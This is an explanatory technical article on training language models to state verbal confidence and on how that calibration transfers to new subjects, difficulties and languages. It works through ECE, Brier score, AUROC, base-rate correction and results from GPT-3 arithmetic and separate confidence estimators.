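# How Well Trained Verbal Confidence Transfers to New Tasks, Harder Questions and Other Languages

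## What confidence fine-tuning teaches and how transfer is measured

Verbal confidence is a probability, or a word standing for one, that a language model writes with its answer, such as "Confidence: 70%". Chat models will give such a number on request, but it often has little to do with how frequently they are right. Confidence fine-tuning is further training meant to fix that, so that about 70% of the answers marked 70% are correct. The approach goes back to Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), whose paper *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to rate its own answers to arithmetic problems. Training uses a particular set of questions, but people then ask the model about other things. Confidence transfers if it stays accurate on those new questions.

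Suppose a developer trains a model to state its confidence on questions from *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), a collection of about 95,000 question-and-answer pairs taken from trivia and quiz-league websites. The questions cover facts such as the country where the Battle of El Alamein took place and the common name for solid CO2. A user then asks the model whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. To prove that Arthur knew English, a lawyer offers the fact that Arthur told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary had robbed the bank. The model answers that this is not hearsay and adds "Confidence: 80%".

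The question comes from *LegalBench* (2023), a benchmark of legal reasoning tasks, and the answer is right. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove the truth of what it asserts, and as *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, the lawyer here is using the statement to prove that Arthur knows English, not that Mary is guilty. But one right answer doesn't show whether 80% was the right confidence. Testing that would require a few hundred legal answers that the model marked 80%, and about four in five should be correct. The model should also give lower confidence on the legal questions it tends to get wrong. If it writes 80% after every legal question, its confidence may match its average accuracy without helping a lawyer decide which answers to check.

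Confidence training on trivia transfers to law only if the model has an internal signal that tracks whether it knows an answer in either subject, and converts that signal into a written percentage the same way for both. Whether these conditions hold depends on what the model learned from the trivia. If it only learned to write 30% after questions about obscure footballers, it has linked low confidence to a topic, which doesn't help it judge its answers about law.

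### What the model trains on

Confidence fine-tuning uses a set of questions with known answers and the model's own attempts at them. The attempts have to be its own because models and people fail at different tasks. Lin and colleagues point out that GPT-3 beat most humans on a computer security quiz but did much worse than them at multiplying three small numbers, so copying human expressions of doubt would have taught it to doubt the wrong answers.

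In supervised learning, each training item consists of a question, the model's answer and a target confidence, and training makes the model more likely to write the target. Choosing the target is difficult because a grade only shows whether an answer was right or wrong. Lin and colleagues sorted their arithmetic problems into narrow types, measured how often GPT-3 got each type right, and used that accuracy as the label for every problem of the type. They acknowledge that this can produce poor labels. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" may get a low label because most two-digit multiplications were hard for the model.

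Later work ties the target more closely to the question. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, proceed as follows:

1. Sample several answers to each question and keep the most common one.
2. Count what share of the samples agree with it.
3. Look up how often answers with that much agreement are in fact correct.
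4. Use that accuracy, with a little random noise added, as the target.

If eight samples in ten agree, and answers with that much agreement are right 60% of the time, the target confidence is 60%. The sampling happens only during training; afterwards the model writes its answer and confidence in a single response. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) uses a simpler target, the share of the model's own samples that were correct, and trains only the confidence part of the output.

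A target of this sort is still the same for every answer to a question, right or wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages the model's success rate on the question with the grade of the particular answer. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains without target numbers, using a loss based on the squared difference between confidence and outcome.

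These choices affect transfer. Labels assigned by problem type teach a model to recognise those types, and the types in an arithmetic set don't occur in a law exam. Labels that differ between two answers to the same question at least push the model towards using signs of error in the answer.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a target either. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence. An automatic checker grades the answer, and the reward is computed from the grade and the confidence. Training then makes high-reward outputs more likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). This method trains the answers as well as the confidence, whereas the supervised methods leave accuracy largely unchanged.

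Models usually also go through other training, commonly in this order: pretraining on a huge body of text, supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference training, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Preference training makes a model more likely to give answers that people, or a reward model trained to imitate their judgments, prefer. Its best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). The last stage, correctness-only reinforcement learning (RLVR), rewards answers that can be checked and are right, regardless of any stated confidence.

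Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document this order for a fully open model. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, instead put RLHF last, after seven other stages, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference training. Chang and colleagues also warn that their order does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage updates the same parameters. This applies equally to confidence learned early in training.

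### Measuring stated confidence

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever numbers the model uses. We can work through the three usual measures with ten invented answers.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared gap |
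|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 5 | 90% | wrong | 0.81 |
| 6 | 60% | right | 0.16 |
| 7 | 60% | right | 0.16 |
| 8 | 60% | wrong | 0.36 |
| 9 | 60% | wrong | 0.36 |
| 10 | 20% | wrong | 0.04 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, with each group weighted by its size. Lower is better. The five answers at 90% were right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.10. The four at 60% were right half the time, a gap of 0.10. The single answer at 20% was wrong, a gap of 0.20. So ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.11. A single answer gives a poor estimate of a group's accuracy, and grouping remains a weakness in real data. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion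 in LLM Evaluation* that the result depends on the choice of groups, which researchers rarely justify.

**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better here too. The last column of the table sums to 1.93, so the score is 0.193. One confident mistake accounts for 0.81 of the sum.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected squared gap is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The rule is attractive as a training signal because overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score.

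**AUROC** is the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every correct answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, describe it as a bet that the correct answer in such a pair has the higher confidence. For example, six correct answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. If the bet wins in 14 of them, ties in 8 and loses in 2, AUROC is (14 + 4) / 24 = 0.75.

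A second model could give the same ten answers but write 60%, its average accuracy, after every one. All ten answers would fall into one group whose confidence equals its accuracy, so ECE would be zero. But every pair would be a tie, so AUROC would be 0.5. On a larger sample ECE would be only near zero, and the stated confidence would still be useless for picking out mistakes. The opposite failure is just as easy to produce, because dividing all the first model's confidences by ten keeps their ranking but makes them meaningless as percentages.

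| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first stated | 0.11 | 0.193 | 0.75 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| First numbers divided by ten | 0.53 | 0.510 | 0.75 |

Someone using only ECE would choose the model that always writes 60%, while someone using only AUROC couldn't tell the first row from the last. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an extreme example of the last row, in which confidence never exceeds 0.1% but AUROC is still perfect.

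The Brier score ranks the rows sensibly because it combines both properties. *EpiCaR* (2026) mentions the standard decomposition into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. For the first row, miscalibration adds 0.013, resolution (the separation of better answers from worse ones) subtracts 0.060, and uncertainty adds 0.240, for a total of 0.193. The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate, the share of questions the model answers correctly, so Brier scores from easy and hard question sets can't be compared directly.

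Many papers use AUC to mean AUROC, but *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses it to mean the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions the model answers.

A transfer test computes such measures before and after confidence fine-tuning, both in-domain (on new questions from the training source) and out-of-domain (on questions from a source not used in training). Accuracy has to be reported alongside them, because a change in accuracy alone can change the calibration error. For example, if a model always writes 90% and reinforcement learning raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.10 even though it has learned nothing about confidence. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the answers fixed and scoring only the confidence. They also compared the trained model with a constant confidence, set to the value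 that scored best on the training set. A trained model that can't beat that constant on new questions has not shown much transfer.

### What can change between training and use

The most obvious way to test transfer is to change the subject of the questions. Steyvers and colleagues trained models on academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia, then tested them on medicine, law and common misconceptions. Another way is to change the difficulty, which changes how often the model is right and therefore how confident it should be on average. In Lin and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training questions and 65% on one of the two test sets.

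The answer format can change too. The hearsay question takes a yes or a no, so a random guess is right about half the time, whereas a random guess at a trivia question is almost never right. A model that can only guess should therefore state a confidence near 50% on the hearsay question and near zero on the trivia question.

Studies also differ in how they ask for confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) fixes an answer and asks the model for the chance that it is right, then for the chance that it is wrong. If the model is consistent, the two numbers add up to 100%. Tian and colleagues ask for confidence either with the answer or in a follow-up message, and as either a number or a phrase like "almost certain". Steyvers and colleagues also ask the model which of two questions it is more likely to get right, which doesn't require a number.

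The question may be in a different language from the training data. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measures both stated and internal confidence in this setting. The model may also change, if its developer trains it further for another purpose after it has learned to state confidence.

These changes usually happen together. Moving from TriviaQA to the hearsay task changes the subject and the answer format, and very likely the base rate. If calibration gets worse, we can't tell from the drop alone which change caused it.

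### Stated confidence and computed confidence

Much of the research on transfer studies confidence estimators rather than confidence that the answering model writes out. An estimator is a probe, an adapter or a separate model that computes the probability that an answer is correct. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compares several, all trained on questions with the model's answers marked right or wrong. The probe is a small network that reads the model's internal activations without changing the model. The other estimators add a small set of trainable weights, called a LoRA adapter, so that the model's features can adjust to the task. In one variant, a prompt asks the adapted model whether the answer is correct, and the estimate is the probability the model computes for "yes" rather than a written statement such as "Confidence: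 90%".

An estimator that reads a model's activations can transfer from trivia to legal questions, for example, only if the same pattern marks correct answers in both and the estimator converts it into the right probability. Verbal confidence also needs a usable internal signal, but the model then has to express it in writing. Anything that affects what a model writes can interfere with that step, including the wording of the request, the language, a habit of using round numbers, and later training to sound helpful. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that stated confidence goes wrong here because the model fails to read out a signal it already has.

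A probe avoids the problem of wording because it doesn't require asking the model about its confidence. But it is fitted to one model's activations, and further training can change those while the probe stays the same. Good transfer by a probe shows that a usable signal exists in the new domain, but not that the model will write the right number there. A user who sees only the text of the hearsay answer can judge the model's confidence only by the written 80%.

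## Why calibration on one set of questions does not guarantee calibration on another

Suppose confidence fine-tuning on trivia has worked perfectly, so that exactly 80% of the trivia answers marked 80% are right. The 80% given for the hearsay question could still be badly wrong, because such a probability is the share of right answers within a group, and that share can differ from one group to another.

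### What a proper scoring rule rewards

The Brier score favours true probabilities, but it isn't obvious what the true probability of a single answer is. As Damani and colleagues point out, once the model has answered, the answer is simply right or wrong, and the uncertainty belongs to a predictor with limited information. Call whatever the model can use to judge its answer the signal, *s*. The average Brier score over the training questions is lowest when the model states, for each value of the signal, the share of training answers with that signal that were right:

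*q*(*s*) = *P*(right | *s*), measured on the training questions

The average covers only the training questions. If legal questions produce signals that trivia never does, the training score doesn't constrain the confidence the model writes for them. Two models with identical training scores could write 20% and 95% after the same legal answer. Even when a legal question produces a signal the model has met before, the confidence that scored best in training reflects accuracy on trivia. If 80% of trivia answers with that signal are right but only 40% of legal ones are, writing 80% earns the best possible training score but is far too confident for law. Every proper scoring rule has this limit, as does Damani and colleagues' theorem about their combined reward.

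Checking the model on fresh trivia questions doesn't help either. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested a similar check on image classifiers, which compute a probability for each label. They adjusted these probabilities with temperature scaling, a one-number correction fitted to held-out images from the training source. ECE was low on ordinary test images but rose sharply as they distorted the images more. On advertising data with scrambled features, the adjusted model had a worse Brier score than the unadjusted one.

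### Correcting for a new base rate

When only the base rate changes, we can calculate how wrong the confidence estimates become. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) starts with a medical example in which researchers train a classifier on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, then use it on a population where the disease has a different frequency. Bayes' rule gives the correction, which works equally well when the two classes are right and wrong answers.

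It is easiest to work in odds, where a probability *p* has odds *p* / (1 − *p*). On the source questions, Bayes' rule gives

stated odds = source base-rate odds × *P*(*s* | right) / *P*(*s* | wrong)

The fraction at the end measures how much more common the signal is among right answers than among wrong ones. Now assume that the signal has the same distribution as before among right answers, and the same distribution as before among wrong ones. The fraction then stays the same on the target questions, and only the base-rate odds change. Dividing the target equation by the source equation gives

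**correct target odds = stated odds × (target base-rate odds ÷ source base-rate odds)**

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's accuracy fell from about 70% on TriviaQA to about 7% on a harder factual set. With those figures, the base-rate odds go from 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 to 0.07/0.93 = 0.075, so the correction divides all odds by 31. A stated 80% has odds of 4, which the correction reduces to 4/31 = 0.129, a probability of about 11%.

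The correction can also raise confidence. If we use the median accuracies in Lin and colleagues' arithmetic experiment as base rates, the rise from 21% to 65% multiplies the odds by about 7, from 0.266 to 1.857. A stated confidence of 30% has odds of 0.429, which the correction raises to 2.99, a probability of about 75%.

| Stated confidence | Correct value if accuracy falls from 70% to 7% | Correct value if accuracy rises from 21% to 65% |
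|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 44% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 75% |
| 50% | 3% | 87% |
| 80% | 11% | 97% |
| 95% | 38% | 99% |

Under this assumption, a model that keeps its old confidence levels is overconfident on harder questions and underconfident on easier ones. Lin and colleagues found GPT-3 underconfident on the easier test set, but the mathematical content had also changed, so the base rate may not fully explain the result.

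A better model would still have this problem. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) take a predictor that gives exactly the right probabilities for two equally common classes, then make one class four times as common as the other. About 80% of the cases that the predictor puts at 50% now belong to the more common class. Podkopaev and Ramdas also prove that the correction for this shift holds for whole groups of similar predictions. The correction can therefore use stated confidence, without access to the model's internals. If answers marked 80% were right 70% of the time on the source questions, the correction should start from 70%.

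The correction is sensitive to small errors in confidence when the base rate changes a lot. When the base rate falls from 70% to 7%, a source confidence of 98% becomes 61%, while 95% becomes 38%. A three-point error that hardly matters on trivia grows to 23 points on the harder set. Models that write confidence in round numbers could easily be off by three points.

Someone also has to know the new base rate. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from ungraded cases with an iterative procedure, the EM algorithm:

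1. Start with the source base rate.
2. Correct every prediction on the new cases.
3. Take the average corrected prediction as the new base rate.
4. Repeat until the estimate stops moving.

In a simulation with equally common classes in the training data, the estimated share of one class was 14.7% when the true share was 10%, and 85.6% when it was 90%. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the procedure is guaranteed to find the true rate only if the classifier is fully calibrated on the source data. It also needs a batch of cases, whereas a user with one hearsay question has only one answer and one confidence number.

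### When the old numbers stay correct

A fall in accuracy doesn't always require a correction. Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions about capital cities and 10% of questions about obscure footballers, and states those numbers as its confidence. On an even mix, its accuracy is 50%. On a set with nine footballer questions for every capital city question, its accuracy drops to 18%, but both confidence levels are still correct, and the model just states the lower one more often. Applying the base-rate correction here would make the model miscalibrated.

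Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the mix of signals changes but each signal still goes with the same chance of being right. The base-rate case is label shift, in which the shares of right and wrong answers change but the distribution of signals within each group stays the same. Real changes of subject are probably some mixture of the two, often with other changes too. For verbal confidence to transfer well, the change must be close to covariate shift, which requires a signal that already reflects how hard the new questions are for the model.

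We can't distinguish covariate shift from label shift using stated confidence alone. Suppose a model averages 80% confidence on its correct trivia answers and 47% on its wrong ones. With 70% accuracy, its mean confidence is also 70%. On a new set, its mean confidence falls to 49%. Its accuracy there is 49% under covariate shift but 7% under label shift, because 0.07 × 80% + 0.93 × 47% is also about 49%. The whole distribution of stated confidence could be identical under both, so the developer has to grade some answers from the new set to tell which shift occurred. The EM procedure needs no graded answers only because it assumes label shift from the start.

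### Failures of scale and failures of ranking

The gap between mean confidence and accuracy also sets a minimum for ECE. Write *w* for a group's share of the answers. Then

ECE = Σ *w* × |accuracy − confidence| ≥ |Σ *w* × (accuracy − confidence)| = |overall accuracy − mean confidence|

The inequality holds because gaps between confidence and accuracy in opposite directions cancel on the right-hand side but not on the left. If the model above averages 49% confidence and is right 7% of the time, its ECE is at least 0.42, however well its confidence ranks its answers. The two sides are equal when all the gaps are in the same direction, as in the earlier ten-answer example, where mean confidence was 0.71, accuracy 0.60 and ECE 0.11.

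ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and in real failures it can be very close to that gap. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained image classifiers to name broad categories such as "dog", then tested them on subtypes, such as kinds of dog, that were absent from training. On the new subtypes, one classifier had a mean confidence of 82.3% and an accuracy of 60.7%, a gap of 21.6 points. Its ECE was 21.7 points, so almost all of its calibration error was overconfidence. But a model can be poorly calibrated even when its mean confidence equals its accuracy. If it gives 90% confidence for half its answers and 50% for the other half, and is right 70% of the time in each half, the averages match but ECE is 20 points.

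Unlike calibration, AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks right answers against wrong ones, so any strictly increasing rescaling of confidence leaves it unchanged. The base-rate correction is such a rescaling, because it multiplies all odds by the same positive number. A change in base rate alone doesn't affect AUROC either, because label shift leaves the distributions of confidence for right and wrong answers unchanged. Under pure label shift, confidence can therefore be badly miscalibrated and still rank answers as well as before.

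A failure of scale is fairly easy to repair. Under pure label shift, a developer needs to learn only the new base rate. A failure of ranking is harder to repair, because an increasing rescaling keeps answers in the same order. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, found both problems in multiple-choice questions in African languages, using the probability that models computed for their chosen option as the measure of confidence. A rescaling fitted separately to each language cut ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but could not change AUROC, which was only 0.60.

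Recalibration also has to use answers from the new set. Xi and colleagues used TriviaQA to fit a non-decreasing rescaling to the verbal confidence of Qwen3-14B, an open model that reasons before answering. On new TriviaQA questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.178 to 0.013. On three other factual sets, the same rescaling only reduced ECE from 0.542 to 0.274, and AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, barely changed from 0.715. The difference between calibration and ranking was clearer with a probe trained on TriviaQA, whose ranking transferred to mathematics problems although its probabilities did not.

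In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on a model's answers in French and tested it in other languages. Ranking got worse fairly steadily as the language became more distant from French, but calibration followed no such pattern. They suggest that distance changes the model's internal activations, which hurts ranking, while calibration depends more on how accuracy changes. This fits the algebra, although their experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

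### When the signal changes its meaning

The base-rate correction assumes that harder questions are like the source questions with some of the right answers removed at random, which would leave the ranking intact. Grimbly tested this on the English versions of the questions. Randomly discarding correct answers left AUROC essentially unchanged, at about 0.82, but AUROC was only 0.54 on the hardest tenth of the questions, with difficulty measured by how often thousands of other models got them wrong. On these questions, the model's confidence was much worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so the assumption failed badly even without a change of subject or language.

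A sign that an answer is right on one set of questions can be a sign that it is wrong on another. Suppose a model judges its answers by how familiar they sound. On trivia, half its answers sound familiar, and 90% of those are right, compared with 30% of the rest. On questions about common misconceptions, the familiar-sounding answer is often the popular mistake, so 20% of the familiar-sounding answers are right, compared with 60% of the rest.

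| | Stated confidence | After base-rate correction | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar-sounding answers | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Other answers | 30% | 16% | 60% |

Overall accuracy has dropped from 60% to 40%, and the correction lowers both confidence numbers accordingly, which makes the low one less accurate. AUROC falls from 0.81 on trivia to 0.29 on misconceptions, so the model would identify its mistakes on misconceptions better if it reversed its confidence ranking, but that would ruin its confidence on trivia. No single conversion from familiarity to a percentage works on both sets, so the model needs another signal to distinguish well-known facts from well-known mistakes.

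Confidence is especially likely to stay high when nothing about the question looks unusual. Su and colleagues compared their unseen subtypes with blurred and otherwise damaged images that reduced one classifier's accuracy by the same amount. Its mean confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the damaged images, but by only 9.9 on the unseen subtypes. On most of their datasets, AUROC also fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on the unseen subtypes, so rescaling couldn't have fixed the problem. These are computed probabilities for images, but a language model faces much the same difficulty with a fluent question that has a popular wrong answer.

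Xi and colleagues looked for errors that a model makes consistently by asking multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer in all four, its average confidence was high on every measure they tried, ranging from 65% to 89%. The probe's average was 67%, and the model they had trained to write the probe's numbers did not detect these errors either.

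## Supervised experiments: how many graded examples transfer needs

A model can't learn from trivia how often it will be right about law, but if the training examples are varied enough, it might learn to rely on signs of error that mean the same thing in both subjects. Kapoor and colleagues found that about 1,000 graded examples (questions with the model's answers, each marked right or wrong) could train a confidence estimator that also worked on subjects almost absent from its training data. Almost any developer could collect that many. But their estimator was a separate adapter that computed a probability, and the answering model never wrote a number itself. Lin and colleagues trained a model to write its confidence, using about ten times as many examples, with more mixed results.

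### GPT-3's stated confidence in arithmetic

Lin and colleagues built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic task with computer-generated questions. They split most kinds further by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written, because these affect how often GPT-3 is right. The training set covered addition and subtraction, including rounding and continuing sequences such as 4, 14, 24, 34. One test set covered multiplication and division, including remainders, percentages and fractions. The other had questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100".

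GPT-3 learned to write its confidence either as a percentage or as one of five words standing for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The words were arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam", which worked slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". The table compares both forms with five alternatives:

- the probability that GPT-3 gave to its own answer, without any training;
- the probability of the word "True" after the answer, from a GPT-3 fine-tuned to label its answers true or false;
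- a constant, set to the value that scored best on the training set;
- a logistic regression that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format;
- a linear probe on GPT-3's embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing each question and answer.

The calibration gap is a version of ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each group.

| Source of confidence | Several right answers: Brier score | Calibration gap | Multiplication and division: Brier score | Calibration gap |
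|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Written word | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Answer probability, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", trained | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |
| Logistic regression | 0.297 | 0.312 | 0.177 | 0.185 |
| Linear probe | 0.312 | 0.301 | 0.140 | 0.142 |

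The paper has two sets of scores for stated confidence because its main results use confidence expressed in numbers, while its comparison with the logistic regression and the probe uses confidence expressed in words.

On the questions with several right answers, the written number had a much better Brier score than the constant, 0.220 against 0.341. On multiplication and division it only matched the constant's Brier score, and its calibration gap was more than twice as large. The untrained answer probability had the best Brier score there, so a developer would have done better to use it and skip confidence training.

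The constant baseline is also easy to beat when accuracy changes between training and testing. We can calculate a harder baseline from the table. A constant's Brier score is *a*(1 − *a*) plus the squared calibration gap, where *a* is GPT-3's accuracy on the test.

Subtracting the squared gap leaves *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the average accuracy. This is 0.244 for the questions with several right answers, which implies an accuracy of about 58%, and 0.146 for multiplication and division, which implies about 18%. The constant is about 26% on both tests.

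A constant confidence equal to the accuracy on each test would therefore have scored 0.244 and 0.146. Neither form of stated confidence beats this constant on both tests. The written number beats it only on the questions with several right answers, and the written word only on multiplication and division. This is a demanding standard, because choosing the constant requires grading answers from the test.

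Lin and colleagues describe numbers and words as performing similarly, and both did tend to succeed and fail on the same kinds of task. But a difference of 0.07 in Brier score is large when the whole advantage over the constant is 0.12. The output format, which has nothing to do with what GPT-3 knows about arithmetic, determined which tests it passed.

### Training in the opposite direction

Lin and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on multiplication and division, then tested it on addition and subtraction and on the questions with several right answers.

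| Source of confidence | Addition and subtraction: Brier score | Calibration gap | Several right answers: Brier score | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.170 | 0.099 | 0.363 | 0.407 |
| Written word | 0.164 | 0.068 | 0.305 | 0.302 |
| Answer probability, untrained | 0.155 | 0.143 | 0.374 | 0.337 |
| Probability of "True", trained | 0.173 | 0.150 | 0.439 | 0.499 |
| Constant | 0.201 | 0.085 | 0.401 | 0.395 |

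Stated confidence transferred well to addition and subtraction, where accuracy was only about eight points higher than in training. On the questions with several right answers, its Brier score worsened from 0.220 to 0.363, and its calibration gap was slightly worse than the constant baseline's. The test and the training method were unchanged, so the difference came from the training questions.

Part of the reason seems to be that this training set had hardly any labels above 50%, because GPT-3 was so bad at multiplication and division. Most of the tasks with several right answers called for higher labels. Lin and colleagues also noticed that the trained model apparently wrote a percentage, such as 96%, only if that exact number had appeared as a label in training. This limit adds to the underconfidence that a higher base rate would cause anyway, and more examples of the same kind would not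 remove it. A training set has to include answers that deserve high confidence as well as ones that deserve low confidence.

### How many examples GPT-3 used

The training set had roughly 10,000 examples, 100 from each narrow type of problem. But every example of a type had the same label, GPT-3's accuracy on that type. The paper lists 109 types of addition and subtraction problems, so the 10,000 grades produced at most 109 different accuracy measurements.

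GPT-3 did not need all the examples either. Lin and colleagues stopped training after about 2,700, because further training no longer improved the Brier score on individual answers. The score stopped improving because the labels recorded GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question, rather than whether each answer was right. For example, if GPT-3 gets one of two questions of the same type right, both carry a label of 50%. A model that wrote 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one would have a perfect Brier score, but training would push both numbers back towards 50%. Past a certain point, fitting the labels more closely makes the confidence less informative. Stopping early did not reduce the amount of grading, however, since estimating accuracy for each type took 100 answers.

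Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning, using even fewer examples. They put up to 50 training examples into the prompt, choosing new ones at random for every test question. With a fixed set, GPT-3 tended to copy the confidence in the last example. Calibration began to improve at 25 examples, and at 50 it was close to that of the fine-tuned model on both test sets. Fifty examples can't cover 109 types of problem, let alone the new ones in the tests, so GPT-3 probably already had some internal measure of difficulty and learned from the examples how to express it as confidence.

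This result is only partly about stated confidence, because Lin and colleagues measured the prompted model's confidence by averaging the values of its five most likely next tokens, weighted by probability. A user would see only the one token the model wrote. The two measures gave similar Brier scores for the fine-tuned model (0.215 and 0.220 for numerical confidence on the questions with several right answers), but the gap was larger when there were few examples.

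A few examples have not reliably helped newer models. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tests three examples in the prompt on three open models. The examples slightly lowered the Brier score of stated confidence for all three models on school mathematics, but raised it for all three on TriviaQA, from 0.246 to 0.272 for Qwen3-8B. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses ten examples taken from each test set, which should be easier than transfer. Across five factual question sets, this cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.48 to 0.36, which is still poor. Neither test contradicts the GPT-3 result, since GPT-3 needed 25 examples before it improved, but a short prompt may not fix a current model's confidence.

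GPT-3 could also have learned a crude rule, such as lower confidence for longer numbers. The logistic regression tests this because it used only features of that kind. On multiplication and division, it did much worse than written words (0.177 against 0.127), so GPT-3 must have learned more than a crude rule there. On the questions with several right answers, the difference was only 0.007. Written numbers did far better than the regression on the questions with several right answers, but lost most of that advantage on multiplication and division. The results are therefore evidence against a crude rule, but on each test the strong evidence comes from only one of the two output formats.

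### Three ways to train a separate estimator

Kapoor and colleagues used a much broader training set of about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, including science exams, word problems, reading comprehension and common sense. They graded the answers of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat versions of all three, then trained three kinds of estimator to predict the grade.

The probe reads the model's last layer of activations after the question and answer. Because the model stays frozen, the probe can use only features the model already computes.

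The **LoRA** estimator adds low-rank adapters to the model. For a large weight matrix *W*, the method keeps *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, which together contain only a small fraction as many numbers. The adapted model uses *W* + *AB* in place of *W*. A small network then turns the adapted model's features into a probability.

The **LoRA + Prompt** estimator has the same adapters but no extra network. The prompt includes a question about correctness with two options, "i" for no and "ii" for yes, and the estimate is the probability of "ii" relative to "i". This lets the adapters build on whatever the model learned about correctness from ordinary text.

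Training the adapters can push the model far from its original behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting. At each token of the answer, it compares the base model's probabilities for the next token, *p*, with the adapted model's, *q*, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*), where *m* = ½(*p* + *q*)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, so the penalty is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Averaged over the six models, the penalty reduced ECE from 0.299 to 0.108, bringing the probabilities closer to actual accuracy. This may be because an adapter trained without the penalty overfits the training grades and becomes overconfident. Average AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716, so the penalty did little to help the estimator tell right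 answers from wrong ones.

### The data curve

The main test was MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Kapoor and colleagues used it in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open form, where the model wrote its own answer without seeing the options. On multiple choice, the frozen probe alone beat the untrained methods. On open answers, good results required both the adapters and the prompt. The untrained models' written percentages ranked answers about as well as the weaker estimators did, but the percentages were poorly calibrated even after correction.

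Kapoor and colleagues trained estimators on between 200 and 20,000 graded examples and tested them on open answers. With about 1,000 examples, the estimators outperformed the untrained yes/no question and a method based on agreement among ten sampled answers. ECE and AUROC kept improving with more examples, but only slightly after about 5,000. The researchers judged 1,000 examples almost as valuable as 20,000.

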